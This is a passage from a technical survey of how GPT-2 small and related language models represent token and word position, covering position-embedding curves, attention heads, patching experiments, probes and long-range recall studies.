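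Autoencoders also divide curves in Meta's newer Llama 3.1 8B. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied the model's curves for years, days of the week and temperatures. Five types of autoencoder spread each curve over more features than are needed in principle to span the space that contains it. These features overlapped, and many of them were active on only part of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues could group the features of one curve by which ones were active together, but not by the similarity of their directions.

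*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model uses the number of characters so far in the line, a signal that can be described as a set of features or as a curve. Ten features track this count, each over its own range. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, with 95% of the variance in six dimensions. The ten features alone reproduce this curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

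Removing those dimensions greatly affected the loss only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the activation for one count with the average activation for another changed whether the model broke the line. GPT-2's position features lack this kind of evidence.

The same paper suggests why the row similarities in GPT-2's table oscillate. If each point on a curve should resemble only its neighbours, but the curve has to fit into a few dimensions, the similarity between points falls below zero as they get farther apart and then rises again. This happened in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The explanation fits GPT-2, but it doesn't account for OPT 125M, whose table lacks the pattern.

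A neuron's active range is part of GPT-2 itself, and it lets the MLP treat one stretch of the curve differently from another. The active ranges of autoencoder features depend partly on the autoencoder's size and training data, which researchers choose.

### Measuring the distance to an earlier copy

A neuron can also combine information about two positions. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* analyses neuron 1168 in the first MLP, which responds when the current token has appeared before, provided the earlier copies are far enough back. L0H5 supplies the position information by spreading its attention over all copies of the current token, so its output contains an average of their position vectors.

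Through L0H5, earlier positions raise the neuron's input in a nearly straight line. By itself, this can't separate a repeated word from a new word near the start of the text. Most of the other first-layer heads attend to nearby tokens, so their output reflects the current position, and their contributions cancel the slope. What remains is proportional to

Σ_j (i_n − i_j) / n

where i_n is the current position and the sum covers all n copies, including the current one. For a word at position 500 with one earlier copy at position 200, the average distance is 150. The post estimates that an average distance of 100 adds about 1.0 to the neuron's input, so this word would add about 1.5. Examples that activate the neuron strongly include words that recur about once a paragraph, while very common words don't activate it.

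The post bases this account mainly on the weights. It doesn't examine the effect of the token vectors or whether later layers use the neuron. It also warns that replacing the heads' outputs with averages from the same position in other texts would be misleading, because the cancelling contributions would hardly change and L0H5 would seem responsible for nearly all of the effect.

*How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally* (Gibson, 2025) proposes a more precise method for short distances. Two heads supply the current token's position vector and the negative of the copy's. Over a short stretch, the difference between the two position vectors points along the curve, and its length is proportional to the distance. But the curve's direction changes with position, so the MLP has to measure the difference along the curve's direction at the current position.

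Gibson's toy model places "sentry" points at regular intervals along the curve and gives each one a pair of neurons. Both neurons become active when the current position is near their sentry. They share an input S, but one adds the distance signal d and the other subtracts it. The MLP outputs the difference between them:

(S + d) − (S − d) = 2d

If S is 3 and d is 0.4, the neurons give 3.4 and 2.6, a difference of 0.8. If noise raises S to 3.5, they give 3.9 and 3.1, and the difference is still 0.8. Gibson compares this to a twisted-pair cable, in which two wires pick up the same interference and the receiver subtracts one signal from the other.

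The next table applies this to a circle that turns 0.9 degrees per position, with a sentry at position 300 and the current token at 310.

| Position of copy | True distance | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|
| 290 | 20 | 20 |
| 270 | 40 | 39 |
| 210 | 100 | 73 |
| 110 | 200 | 20 |

The method works well for close copies, but on this circle it can't distinguish a distance of 200 from one of 20. L0H1 attends mainly to nearby copies, so it would suit this method better than L0H5. Gibson notes that noise can still cause errors where one sentry takes over from the next, and that the method fails if the curve passes close to itself.

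The post says only that GPT-2 "appears" to use this mechanism and gives no measurements from the model. If GPT-2 uses it, its first MLP should contain pairs of position neurons with nearly the same active range and opposite effects on the output. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found very few neurons with nearly identical weights, but a handful of such pairs would barely change their totals. Removing one neuron from a suspected pair would test this clearly, because the shared input would no longer cancel. In the example above, the output would rise from 0.8 to 3.4.

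## Counting words and names instead of tokens

GPT-2's position table numbers tokens, but grammar depends on words. The vocabulary has one token for " Alexander" but splits " Neel" into " Ne" and "el", so the previous word may start one, two or several tokens back. In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, Nanda suggests that models therefore work out positions such as "second name" or "fourth word". These emergent positions would also be compact, because a head referring to one of two names could pass on only whether it came first or second, rather than which of thousands of possible names it was.

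### Two signals about a repeated name

The idea came from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They call this task indirect object identification and measure success by the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before softmax turns scores into probabilities. The average difference is 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

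Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads. The table shows the main steps, with each token's position index in brackets.

| Heads | Active at | Attend to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads L2H2 and L4H11 | "went" (4) | First "John" (3) | Mark "went" as the token after "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads L0H1 and L3H0 | Second "John" (9) | First "John" (3) | Mark "John" as a repeat |
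| Induction heads in layers 5 and 6 | Second "John" (9) | "went" (4) | Also mark "John" as a repeat |
| S-inhibition heads L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10 | Last "to" (13) | Second "John" (9) | Steer later heads away from the first "John" |
| Name movers L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 | Last "to" (13) | "Mary" (1) | Raise the score of "Mary" |

The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") could steer the name movers with a token signal, which would identify the name to avoid regardless of its position, or with a position signal, which would identify the position to avoid regardless of which name is there.

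To separate the two, Wang and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on altered sentences, saved the outputs of the S-inhibition heads, and inserted them into the run on the original sentence. The names in the table illustrate the six cases.

| Names in the sentence that supplies the outputs | Position signal | Token signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | Original | Original | 3.55 |
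| Anna and Paul … Paul | Original | Unrelated | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary | Original | Reversed | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | Reversed | Original | −0.99 |
| Paul and Anna … Paul | Reversed | Unrelated | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary | Reversed | Reversed | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal is enough to make the model prefer "John", while reversing the token signal isn't. Wang and colleagues summarise the results as

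logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

where P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or reversed token signal. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect. All six measured values are slightly above the formula's, by 0.28 on average, so a small part of the preference for "Mary" probably comes from something else.

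The position signal starts in the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in their outputs from sentences with an altered position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching in outputs from sentences that changed the repeated name but not its place had less than 8% of that effect. The S-inhibition heads can get the name from the second "John", which receives about half of their attention.

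### "Second name" or "after 'and'"

The position signal doesn't depend on the position index. When Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences with longer openings, the logit difference only moved from 3.56 to 3.57. They expected the signal to mostly encode the distance between the two mentions of "John", which this test had kept the same. Nanda suggested that GPT-2 might instead track whether a name is the first or second in the sentence.

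*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* tested both ideas and found support for neither. It found three learned features in layer 5 that noticeably lowered the logit difference when set to zero. All three seem to respond to a repeated token whose earlier copy came directly before or after "and".

The paper then checked this without the features, by patching the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John". When the outputs came from sentences with different names and extra text both at the start and between the two mentions, the model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where setting the outputs to zero counts as 0%. The extra text changed the distance between the mentions, so distance can't be the main signal. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", the model kept just 43%. That change left the order of the names intact, so a pure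 "second name" signal should have survived it.

GPT-2 could get this cue from a neighbouring word, without counting. If "John" comes second, a previous-token head can copy "and" into its position. If "John" comes first, the induction heads attend to the next token, which is "and".

The remaining 43% could reflect a weaker signal of name order. "Alongside" is also an unusual way to join two names, and it may disturb these layers for other reasons. The test didn't patch the duplicate-token heads in layers 0 and 3, which could also carry some order information.

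### Patches that create an effect

A signal with two values could lie along a single direction in the model's activations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked for one with a method called distributed alignment search. It patches only the part of an activation that lies along a direction v of length 1:

a_new = a + (v · a′ − v · a) v

Here a is the activation on the original sentence, and a′ is the activation on a sentence with the first two names swapped. The search adjusts v until the patch makes the model answer as if the names were swapped.

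Makelov and colleagues warn that such a patch can work through a route the model doesn't normally use. Their example is a small network that turns an input x into three numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h_2 + h_3, which equals x. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0. Suppose x is 1, and we patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the activation for an input of 5. The patch changes h from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network normally passes the input through h_3 alone, but the patched direction seems to carry it because the patch turns a difference in h_1 into a nonzero h_2.

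They found the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. In the table, a fall of more than 100% means the average preference switches to the repeated name.

| What the patch replaces | Fall in logit difference | Answers that become the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| A direction in the layer-8 MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
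| The whole layer-8 MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| A direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |

An MLP's 3,072 neurons add only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activity have no effect on the output. The layer-8 MLP direction depends heavily on those dimensions. Makelov and colleagues found a stronger direction of this kind after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The direction in the residual stream passes the same check, and the S-inhibition heads are the only heads whose output along it depends on the order of the names.

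Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that a direction the model uses can fail the check. In the small network, patching along h_3 correctly raises the output from 1 to 5. But h_3 also has a part that can't affect the output, because changes in h_2 and h_3 can cancel. Without that part, the patch raises the output only to 1.8. Wu and colleagues also think the 46.7% figure is misleading, since only 4.2% of the answers changed. They interpret this as a failure to find the signal in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure, arguing that several components share the signal, so one of them can matter without changing the answer on its own.

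The reply shows that the check isn't decisive by itself. Two other results are better evidence against the MLP direction: random weights also produce such a direction, and patching the whole MLP doesn't weaken the model's preference for the right name. The MLP could still contain two position signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues concede this possibility but find it unlikely, because their argument predicts a similar direction in every MLP that lies between two communicating heads.

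The two groups agree on where the signal is. In Wu and colleagues' own search, patching one direction produced the intended answer 70% of the time in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% of the time in the MLP. They also found the signal spread over several heads. Patching a direction in a single layer-8 head never produced the intended answer, and patching one across L8H6 and L8H10 produced it less than 20% of the time.

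Neither search can distinguish "second name" from "after 'and'", because every sentence joins the two names with "and". The criticism also doesn't apply directly to Wang and colleagues' test of the two signals, because that test replaced whole head outputs instead of searching for a direction.

### Finding the first word of an acronym

Acronyms depend more directly on word order. After "The Chief Executive Officer (", the model should produce C, then E, then O. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) tested GPT-2 small on 800 prompts with unfamiliar names, such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (". Each of the three words was two tokens, its capital letter and the rest.

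García-Carrasco and colleagues found a circuit of eight heads. The four most important, L8H11, L9H9, L10H10 and L11H4, attend to the capital letter of the next word and raise the score of that letter. The other four (L1H0, L2H2, L4H11 and L5H8) pass on information about earlier words. When the researchers fixed all other heads at their average outputs, the model did the task at least as well as before. But all the prompts have the same layout, so if the averages were computed separately for each position, the fixed heads still supplied any signal that depends only on position.

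The model can use the letters already in the acronym to find its place when predicting the second and third letters, but it has to locate the first word some other way. García-Carrasco and colleagues swapped the position embeddings of the first and third capital letters, and L8H11's attention hardly changed. They then swapped the attention a group of heads gave from those two letters to the beginning-of-text token, which had a much larger effect, mainly on the first letter. With both swaps, the model on average predicted the third word's letter first.

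Attention to the beginning-of-text token generally decreases at later positions, so it can indicate how far into the text a word is, as it does in L1H3 and L1H8. In those heads, either the causal mask or the position embedding in the query could cause the decrease. The acronym result suggests that the mask is the cause, because if the position embedding were responsible, the decrease should have moved with the embedding in the first swap. This evidence is indirect because the comparison uses L8H11's attention, not the earlier heads' attention to the beginning-of-text token.

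The signal seems to encode roughly how early or late a word appears, rather than a count of words. A count should also distinguish the first word from the second, but only swapping the first and third words had a considerable effect. The capitals are also always at positions 2, 4 and 6, so these prompts can't separate word order from token position. However, García-Carrasco and colleagues report the same results for made-up words of two to four tokens, which makes a fixed position index a less likely explanation.

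### Probes for word order

Nanda looked for a word count with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to find out what information they contain. Each prompt had the same opening of about 19 tokens, followed by seven random lowercase words of one to three tokens each. The probe had to predict each word's position among the seven, from first to seventh, using the residual stream after layer 3 at the word's last token. Nanda trained it on 10,000 examples and tested it on words that were not in the training prompts.

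The probe distinguished word index from absolute position, since its predictions for tokens at the same position were strongly skewed towards the correct word index. It separated the second word from the third very clearly but did much worse on later words. Nanda didn't record the overall accuracy and describes the work as a few hours of rough experiments.

Nanda also didn't balance the positions, so the position index was a strong clue. If word lengths of one, two and three tokens are equally likely, guessing from the position index alone gives the right word about 55% of the time, compared with 14% for random guesses. A leading space is another clue, because the last token of a word starts with a space only if the word is a single token, and at a given position, more words have gone by if the words are shorter. The table shows the chances for a word that ends at the fourth token after the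 opening.

| What the guesser knows | Second word | Third word | Fourth word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 73% | 24% | 3% |
| Position, and the token starts with a space | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Position, and the token doesn't start with a space | 86% | 14% | 0% |

With only these two clues, the best guess here is always "second word". Nanda's probe could recognise third words at the same positions as second words, so the activations must contain more information than these two clues. But Nanda tried only one opening and one layer, and didn't test whether GPT-2 uses that information.

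In *Probing for Emergent Relative Word Representation in GPT-2*, Baldwin and Newkirk, two students at Northwestern University, repeated the experiment with ten random words. Their layer-3 probe was right about 75% of the time, identifying over 99% of first words but only 41% of ninth words. The words came from a list of common English words, many of which are single tokens, so position index was probably an even stronger clue than in Nanda's prompts.

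Baldwin and Newkirk's test on natural sentences is more informative. Some sentences had over 100 words, so they grouped word positions into bins of roughly equal size and trained probes to predict the bin.

| Text | Bins | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown corpus | 5 | 79% | 20% |
| Brown corpus | 10 | 63% | 10% |
| Presidential speeches | 5 | 64% | 20% |
| Presidential speeches | 10 | 45% | 10% |
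| Presidential speeches | 20 | 30% | 5% |

Probes on a GPT-2 with random weights did no better than chance. Each input contained several sentences, so a token's position index is much less informative about its place in its own sentence. But natural sentences contain other clues, such as a capital letter at the start or a full stop just before it. The probe for the start of a sentence didn't respond to the full stops in "George R. R. Martin", so it wasn't simply detecting full stops. It could still have relied on capital letters or grammar. Baldwin and Newkirk didn't change the activations to test whether the model's predictions depend on them.

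### How a head could count words

Nanda suggests a mechanism for counting words, but nobody appears to have tested it. A head would attend only to the full stop or line break before the current sentence, which serves as an anchor, and to every later token that starts with a space, which marks the start of a word. Each word start would add the same vector to the head's output and the anchor would add nothing, so the size of the output would depend on the number of words since the anchor.

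Nanda's example gives the anchor an attention score of 3 and each word start a score of 1. After n words, the share of attention on word starts is

n e¹ / (e³ + n e¹) = n / (n + 7.4)

| Words since the anchor | Attention on word starts | Increase from the last word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12 points |
| 2 | 21% | 9 points |
| 3 | 29% | 8 points |
| 5 | 40% | 5 points |
| 10 | 58% | 3 points |
| 20 | 73% | 1 point |

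An MLP could then turn these sizes into a separate direction for each count. The steps between sizes shrink quickly, which would explain why the probes do well on early words but badly on later ones. For the same reason, GPT-2 could represent "third word of the fifth sentence" but probably not "word 98". The learned features that track distance from the start of a sentence are consistent with this, though that distance could be in tokens instead of words.

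A head like this marks position by its attention to a nearby full stop, just as other heads do by their attention to the first token. It would leave a count in the residual stream even if its purpose were something else, so a successful probe can't show that GPT-2 depends on the count.

Nanda proposes patching between two word lists to find the heads responsible. The fourth token ends the second word if the words have three tokens and one token, but it ends the third word if they have one, two and one. It has the same position index and a leading space in both lists, so neither the position nor the space can explain a difference in the probe's output. One could then test whether GPT-2 uses the count by changing the residual stream along the probe's directions and looking for heads that no longer attend to the previous word.

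## Position over long distances

GPT-2 small's count of words probably becomes imprecise after about a dozen, but its position table covers 1,024 tokens. The model's ability to locate a token hundreds of positions back depends on how well it can tell distant rows of that table apart. Many tasks that reach far back in a text may not require this.

### What a helix can resolve

Take an invented helix with a radius of 3 that turns once every 300 positions and moves 0.005 along its axis at each step. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from GPT-2. The distance between two points k positions apart is

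√( (6 sin 0.6k°)² + (0.005k)² )

| Positions apart | Separation around the circle | Separation along the axis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| 24 | 1.49 | 0.12 | 1.50 |
| 150 | 6.00 | 0.75 | 6.05 |
| 300 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 600 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

After a full turn, the circular part of the embedding is back where it started, so positions one turn apart are separated only by the drift along the axis. The embeddings of positions 300 apart are therefore as close together as those of positions 24 apart.

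Suppose token vectors and the outputs of other heads displace a position vector by 0.3 in each direction. This causes an error of about 5 positions around the circle and 60 along the axis. The error along the axis is small enough that the model can still identify the correct turn, so the two readings together locate the token to within about 5 positions. If the displacement is 1, the error along the axis grows to 200 positions, which is more than half a turn, so the model could confuse position 200 with position 500.

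A further limit on attention is that a head's score must peak at a distant token to select it, and the top of a cosine wave is flat. In L0H1, the position–position term ranges over about 40, or 5 after division by 8. A wave with that range on the invented helix drops by only 1 at 44 positions from its peak, so tokens at that distance still get 37% of the peak's weight. Such a head can favour a region of about 90 tokens but can't select a single token within it. L2H2 uses the steep part of the wave instead, but that doesn't work for a target 300 positions back, because the causal mask doesn't remove the tokens just after the target.

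The real table contains more detail than three coordinates. *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* (2020) reports that a linear regression on GPT-2's first 512 rows recovers their positions with an average error of 1.03, compared with 6.06 for RoBERTa and 34.14 for BERT. The regression was tested on held-out rows, but the fit had more coefficients than rows, and many of the held-out rows may have had close neighbours among the fitted ones. An attention head has a harder task than the regression because it compresses the stream, which contains much more than position, to 64 numbers.

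### Moving a sentence to later positions

If GPT-2 used only relative position, it would process a sentence the same way wherever the sentence started. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, tested this by giving a sentence later rows of the position embedding table without putting any text before it. With a shift of 100, the opening special token keeps row 0 and the following tokens get rows 101, 102 and so on, so the distances between the words stay the same.

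GPT-2 was tested on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of English sentences in which one sentence is grammatical and the other isn't. A model is right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the lower perplexity. GPT-2 did much worse when the positions were shifted, and over 70% of the sentences had their lowest perplexity with no shift. This percentage doesn't measure how much lower the perplexity was.

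Sinha and colleagues also measured how far back each GPT-2 head attended on average across 5,000 sentences, and shifting positions by 100, 200 and 300 drastically changed that distance in every layer. In their example from GPT-2 medium, the model normally continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but continues it with "the" after a shift of ten. The shifted prompt has two added special tokens, so the shift may not be the only cause.

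These results show that GPT-2 depends on absolute position, but not that it handles a sentence badly when 300 tokens of real text come before it. In the test, a token may have row 305 of the position table while it can attend to only a handful of earlier tokens. The table and the causal mask then give conflicting information, which never happens in training. Sinha and colleagues suspect that a conflict of this kind is the cause, and RoBERTa, which has no causal mask, was far less affected. But RoBERTa was also trained on a different task, so the comparison doesn't settle the cause.

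All the models did much better when the first token kept row 0. In GPT-2 this is probably because of the attention sink, which almost disappears without that row.

Sinha and colleagues mainly used OPT for tests with longer prompts, after GPT-2 behaved similarly in initial experiments. Shifting the positions usually lowered accuracy, but by less when the prompt contained five worked examples. In a longer prompt, the number of tokens available to the model is closer to the row number of its position embedding, though worked examples also help in other ways. Some prompts did best at a shifted position, so a larger shift doesn't always lower accuracy more.

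The problem remained after fine-tuning. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and other models on three language tasks with positions shifted by 0 to 300. On average, the models did worse when the test shift differed from the training shift. Even when the two matched, the models did worse at later positions than with no shift.

### Recall across hundreds of tokens

GPT-2 small can repeat a list of words from several hundred tokens earlier almost perfectly. Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022), in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, gave the released model short stories in which a character writes down a list of nouns and later reads it again. They compared the model's surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives to a word, on the second list with its surprisal on the first.

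| Second list of ten unrelated nouns | Surprisal relative to the first list |
|---|---|
| Same nouns, same order | 2% |
| Same nouns, different order | 58% |
| New nouns | 96% |

If a noun had a surprisal of 12 bits in the first list, which is a probability of 1 in 4,096, then 2% of that surprisal would correspond to a probability of about 85%. These figures are for lists separated by 26 tokens of text. Lengthening that text to 99, 194 or 435 tokens made little difference.

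The model clearly retrieves the order of the nouns, but it doesn't need to locate them by position, because each noun can cue the next. Commas separate the nouns, so a head that matched only the current token would find nine commas in the first list, each followed by a different noun. The model therefore also has to match the noun before the comma. The first noun in the second list has no such cue, and Armeni and colleagues left it out of the averages.

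Shuffling the rows of the query and key matrices in every layer raised the model's surprisal on an exact repeat of a list of related nouns from 3% to 90% of its surprisal on the first list. The model also no longer did better on exact repeats than on reordered lists. Recall therefore depends on learned attention, though the experiment doesn't identify which heads are involved.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways an induction head could find the next word. Suppose a text contains "Marta Kowalski" and, 500 tokens later, "Marta" again. In K-composition, a previous-token head copies "Marta" to "Kowalski", and the induction head matches the second "Marta" to that copy, so the model needs position only for the one-token step. In Q-composition, a duplicate-token head copies the position of the first "Marta"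 to the second, and the induction head attends to the token one position after the first. This requires precise position information from 500 tokens back. On the invented helix, the positions of the first "Marta" and "Kowalski" would be only 0.06 apart.

Both mechanisms come from work on small models with two attention layers, and Ji-An and colleagues don't establish which one GPT-2 small uses. They measured its attention on repeated random tokens. L5H1, the head with the clearest induction pattern, scored tokens close to the right one higher than tokens farther away, and tokens after the match higher than those before it. A smooth position signal would produce these scores, but so would previous-token heads that also copy some information from two or three tokens back.

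The width of the peak could help decide between them. Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, measured it in models of GPT-2's design that they trained themselves. Their prompt had 500 common tokens in random order followed by an exact repeat, so every earlier copy was 500 positions back. They took the heads whose score peaked just after the matching token and fitted the decline with

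a e^(−t/τ)

where t is the distance past the match and τ the distance over which the score falls to 37%. In most of these heads τ was between 2 and 4 tokens, much narrower than the 90-token region of the invented helix. The decline appeared only after the match, not before it.

This favours content matching, but it is weak evidence about the released GPT-2. The fits come from models trained on Wikipedia articles, and the attention heads in those models hardly did induction. Their average induction score, the share of attention on the right tokens, rose from 0.0007 before training to only 0.0024 after it. A model trained on about 10 billion tokens of web text reached 0.05, but its curves were too irregular for the same analysis.

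Mistry and colleagues also multiplied the position vectors by different factors during training.

| Strength of position vectors | Perplexity | Heads that peak just after the match | Average induction score | Average τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8 | 6 | 0.0010 | 29.1 |
| 0.5 | 19.8 | 25 | 0.0006 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 19.8 | 20 | 0.0024 | 3.1 |
| 1.5 | 19.7 | 15 | 0.0038 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 19.8 | 13 | 0.0055 | 34.1 |

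Stronger position vectors generally gave stronger induction, perhaps because they make the previous token easier to find. Perplexity stayed the same, so either these models gained little from induction on ordinary text or they made up for its absence in other ways.

Mistry and colleagues tested the models' output by giving them 500 tokens and then repeating the middle one. Training made the models assign about ten times as much probability to the token that had followed it the first time. Removing the strongest induction heads, about 5% of all heads, eliminated this effect.

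There are fewer tests of how prediction error changes with position. On 2,000 web texts, Ji-An and colleagues compared the released model's loss at token 500 with its loss at token 50. Removing the 10% of heads whose attention was most like human recall reduced the later token's advantage more than removing random heads did. However, this measure combines the effects of position and context length, because token 500 also has ten times as much text before it.

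### How far the internal findings reach

Most studies of GPT-2 small's internal handling of position cover half of the window or less.

| Finding | Positions covered | What may change later in the window |
|---|---|---|
| Slope and wave in the first layer's scores | Slope over the whole table, wave mainly for a query at 500 | The number of distant peaks |
| Cause of the attention sink | 40 tokens | The share of attention on position 0 |
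| Second position signal from early heads | 8 to 191 | The difference between neighbouring positions |
| Word counts in lists of random words | About 20 to 40 | Whether any count remains |
| Positional kernels in later layers | Query at 512 | Whether broad kernels stay uniform |

The first-layer result is the most likely to extend to 1,024 tokens, because Kamoda and colleagues read it from the weights and the slope continues almost to the end of the table. A query at position 1000 has more peaks of the wave behind it, but the slope lowers distant peaks more than near ones.

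*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* reports qualitatively equivalent results at other lengths. The sink should therefore have the same cause in longer texts, though its size may differ.

The second position signal that Adler and colleagues found is more doubtful. If the first token always has 200 times the weight of any other, as in the earlier example, L1H3's attention to it falls by 0.13 percentage points from position 190 to 191, but by only 0.014 points from position 1000 to 1001. The signal would still separate early from late positions, but the difference between neighbouring positions would be about a tenth as large near position 1000 as near position 190.

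A kernel that looks uniform at 512 tokens may decline slowly. If a head's weight fell to 37% over 2,000 positions, the oldest token would have 77% of the newest token's weight at position 512 and 60% at position 1023. The autoencoder trained on 128-token texts had a similar problem at later positions.

### Content, region or distance

One explanation of long-range behaviour is that heads find distant text by its content and ignore its position. The noun lists support this, since 400 more tokens hardly affected recall. The nearly uniform kernels of GPT-2's induction heads also support it. Copying still worked when Yedidia averaged neighbouring rows of the position table, though only on a fairly short prompt.

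Heads could also use position coarsely, to favour one part of the text over another. This would help if "Marta" had appeared with two different surnames, since the more recent one is usually the better guess. In Mistry and colleagues' models at normal strength, induction heads' scores rose by about 0.003 per token towards the recent end of the text. If these scores go directly into softmax, a match 500 tokens more recent gets about four times the weight. Coarse position also seems to be available where such heads would use it. Haviv and colleagues could predict absolute position well from the middle layers of their own models, with or without a position table, and less well from the final layers. Heads may not use this information, however.

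A third possibility is that GPT-2 computes the distance to an earlier copy. The evidence so far is the weight-based analysis of one neuron in the first MLP and Gibson's toy model of paired neurons.

Heads may differ, so a test has to target particular components. One could take a text with "Marta Kowalski" near position 300 and "Marta" again near position 800, and, just before an induction head reads the residual stream, subtract the average position signal for the original position and add the average signal for a position 150 tokens later. Unlike Sinha and colleagues' shifts, this wouldn't make the position embeddings conflict with the causal mask, because averages over real texts include the effects of both. The accompanying table gives the expected change in the model's score for "Kowalski".

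| Position signal moved by 150 | Content only | Region of the text | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At "Marta Kowalski" | None | Changes | Changes |
| At the second "Marta" | None | None | Changes |
| At both | None | Changes | None |

Testing the first-layer neuron would require making the edits at the model's input, where the mask has not yet had any effect. The method would also wrongly suggest that a head uses the region if the head lowers scores in proportion to distance, because moving the second "Marta" changes all its scores by the same amount and leaves the softmax output unchanged. For signals that do respond to the move, repeating the test with moves of 1, 10 and 50 positions would show how precise they are.
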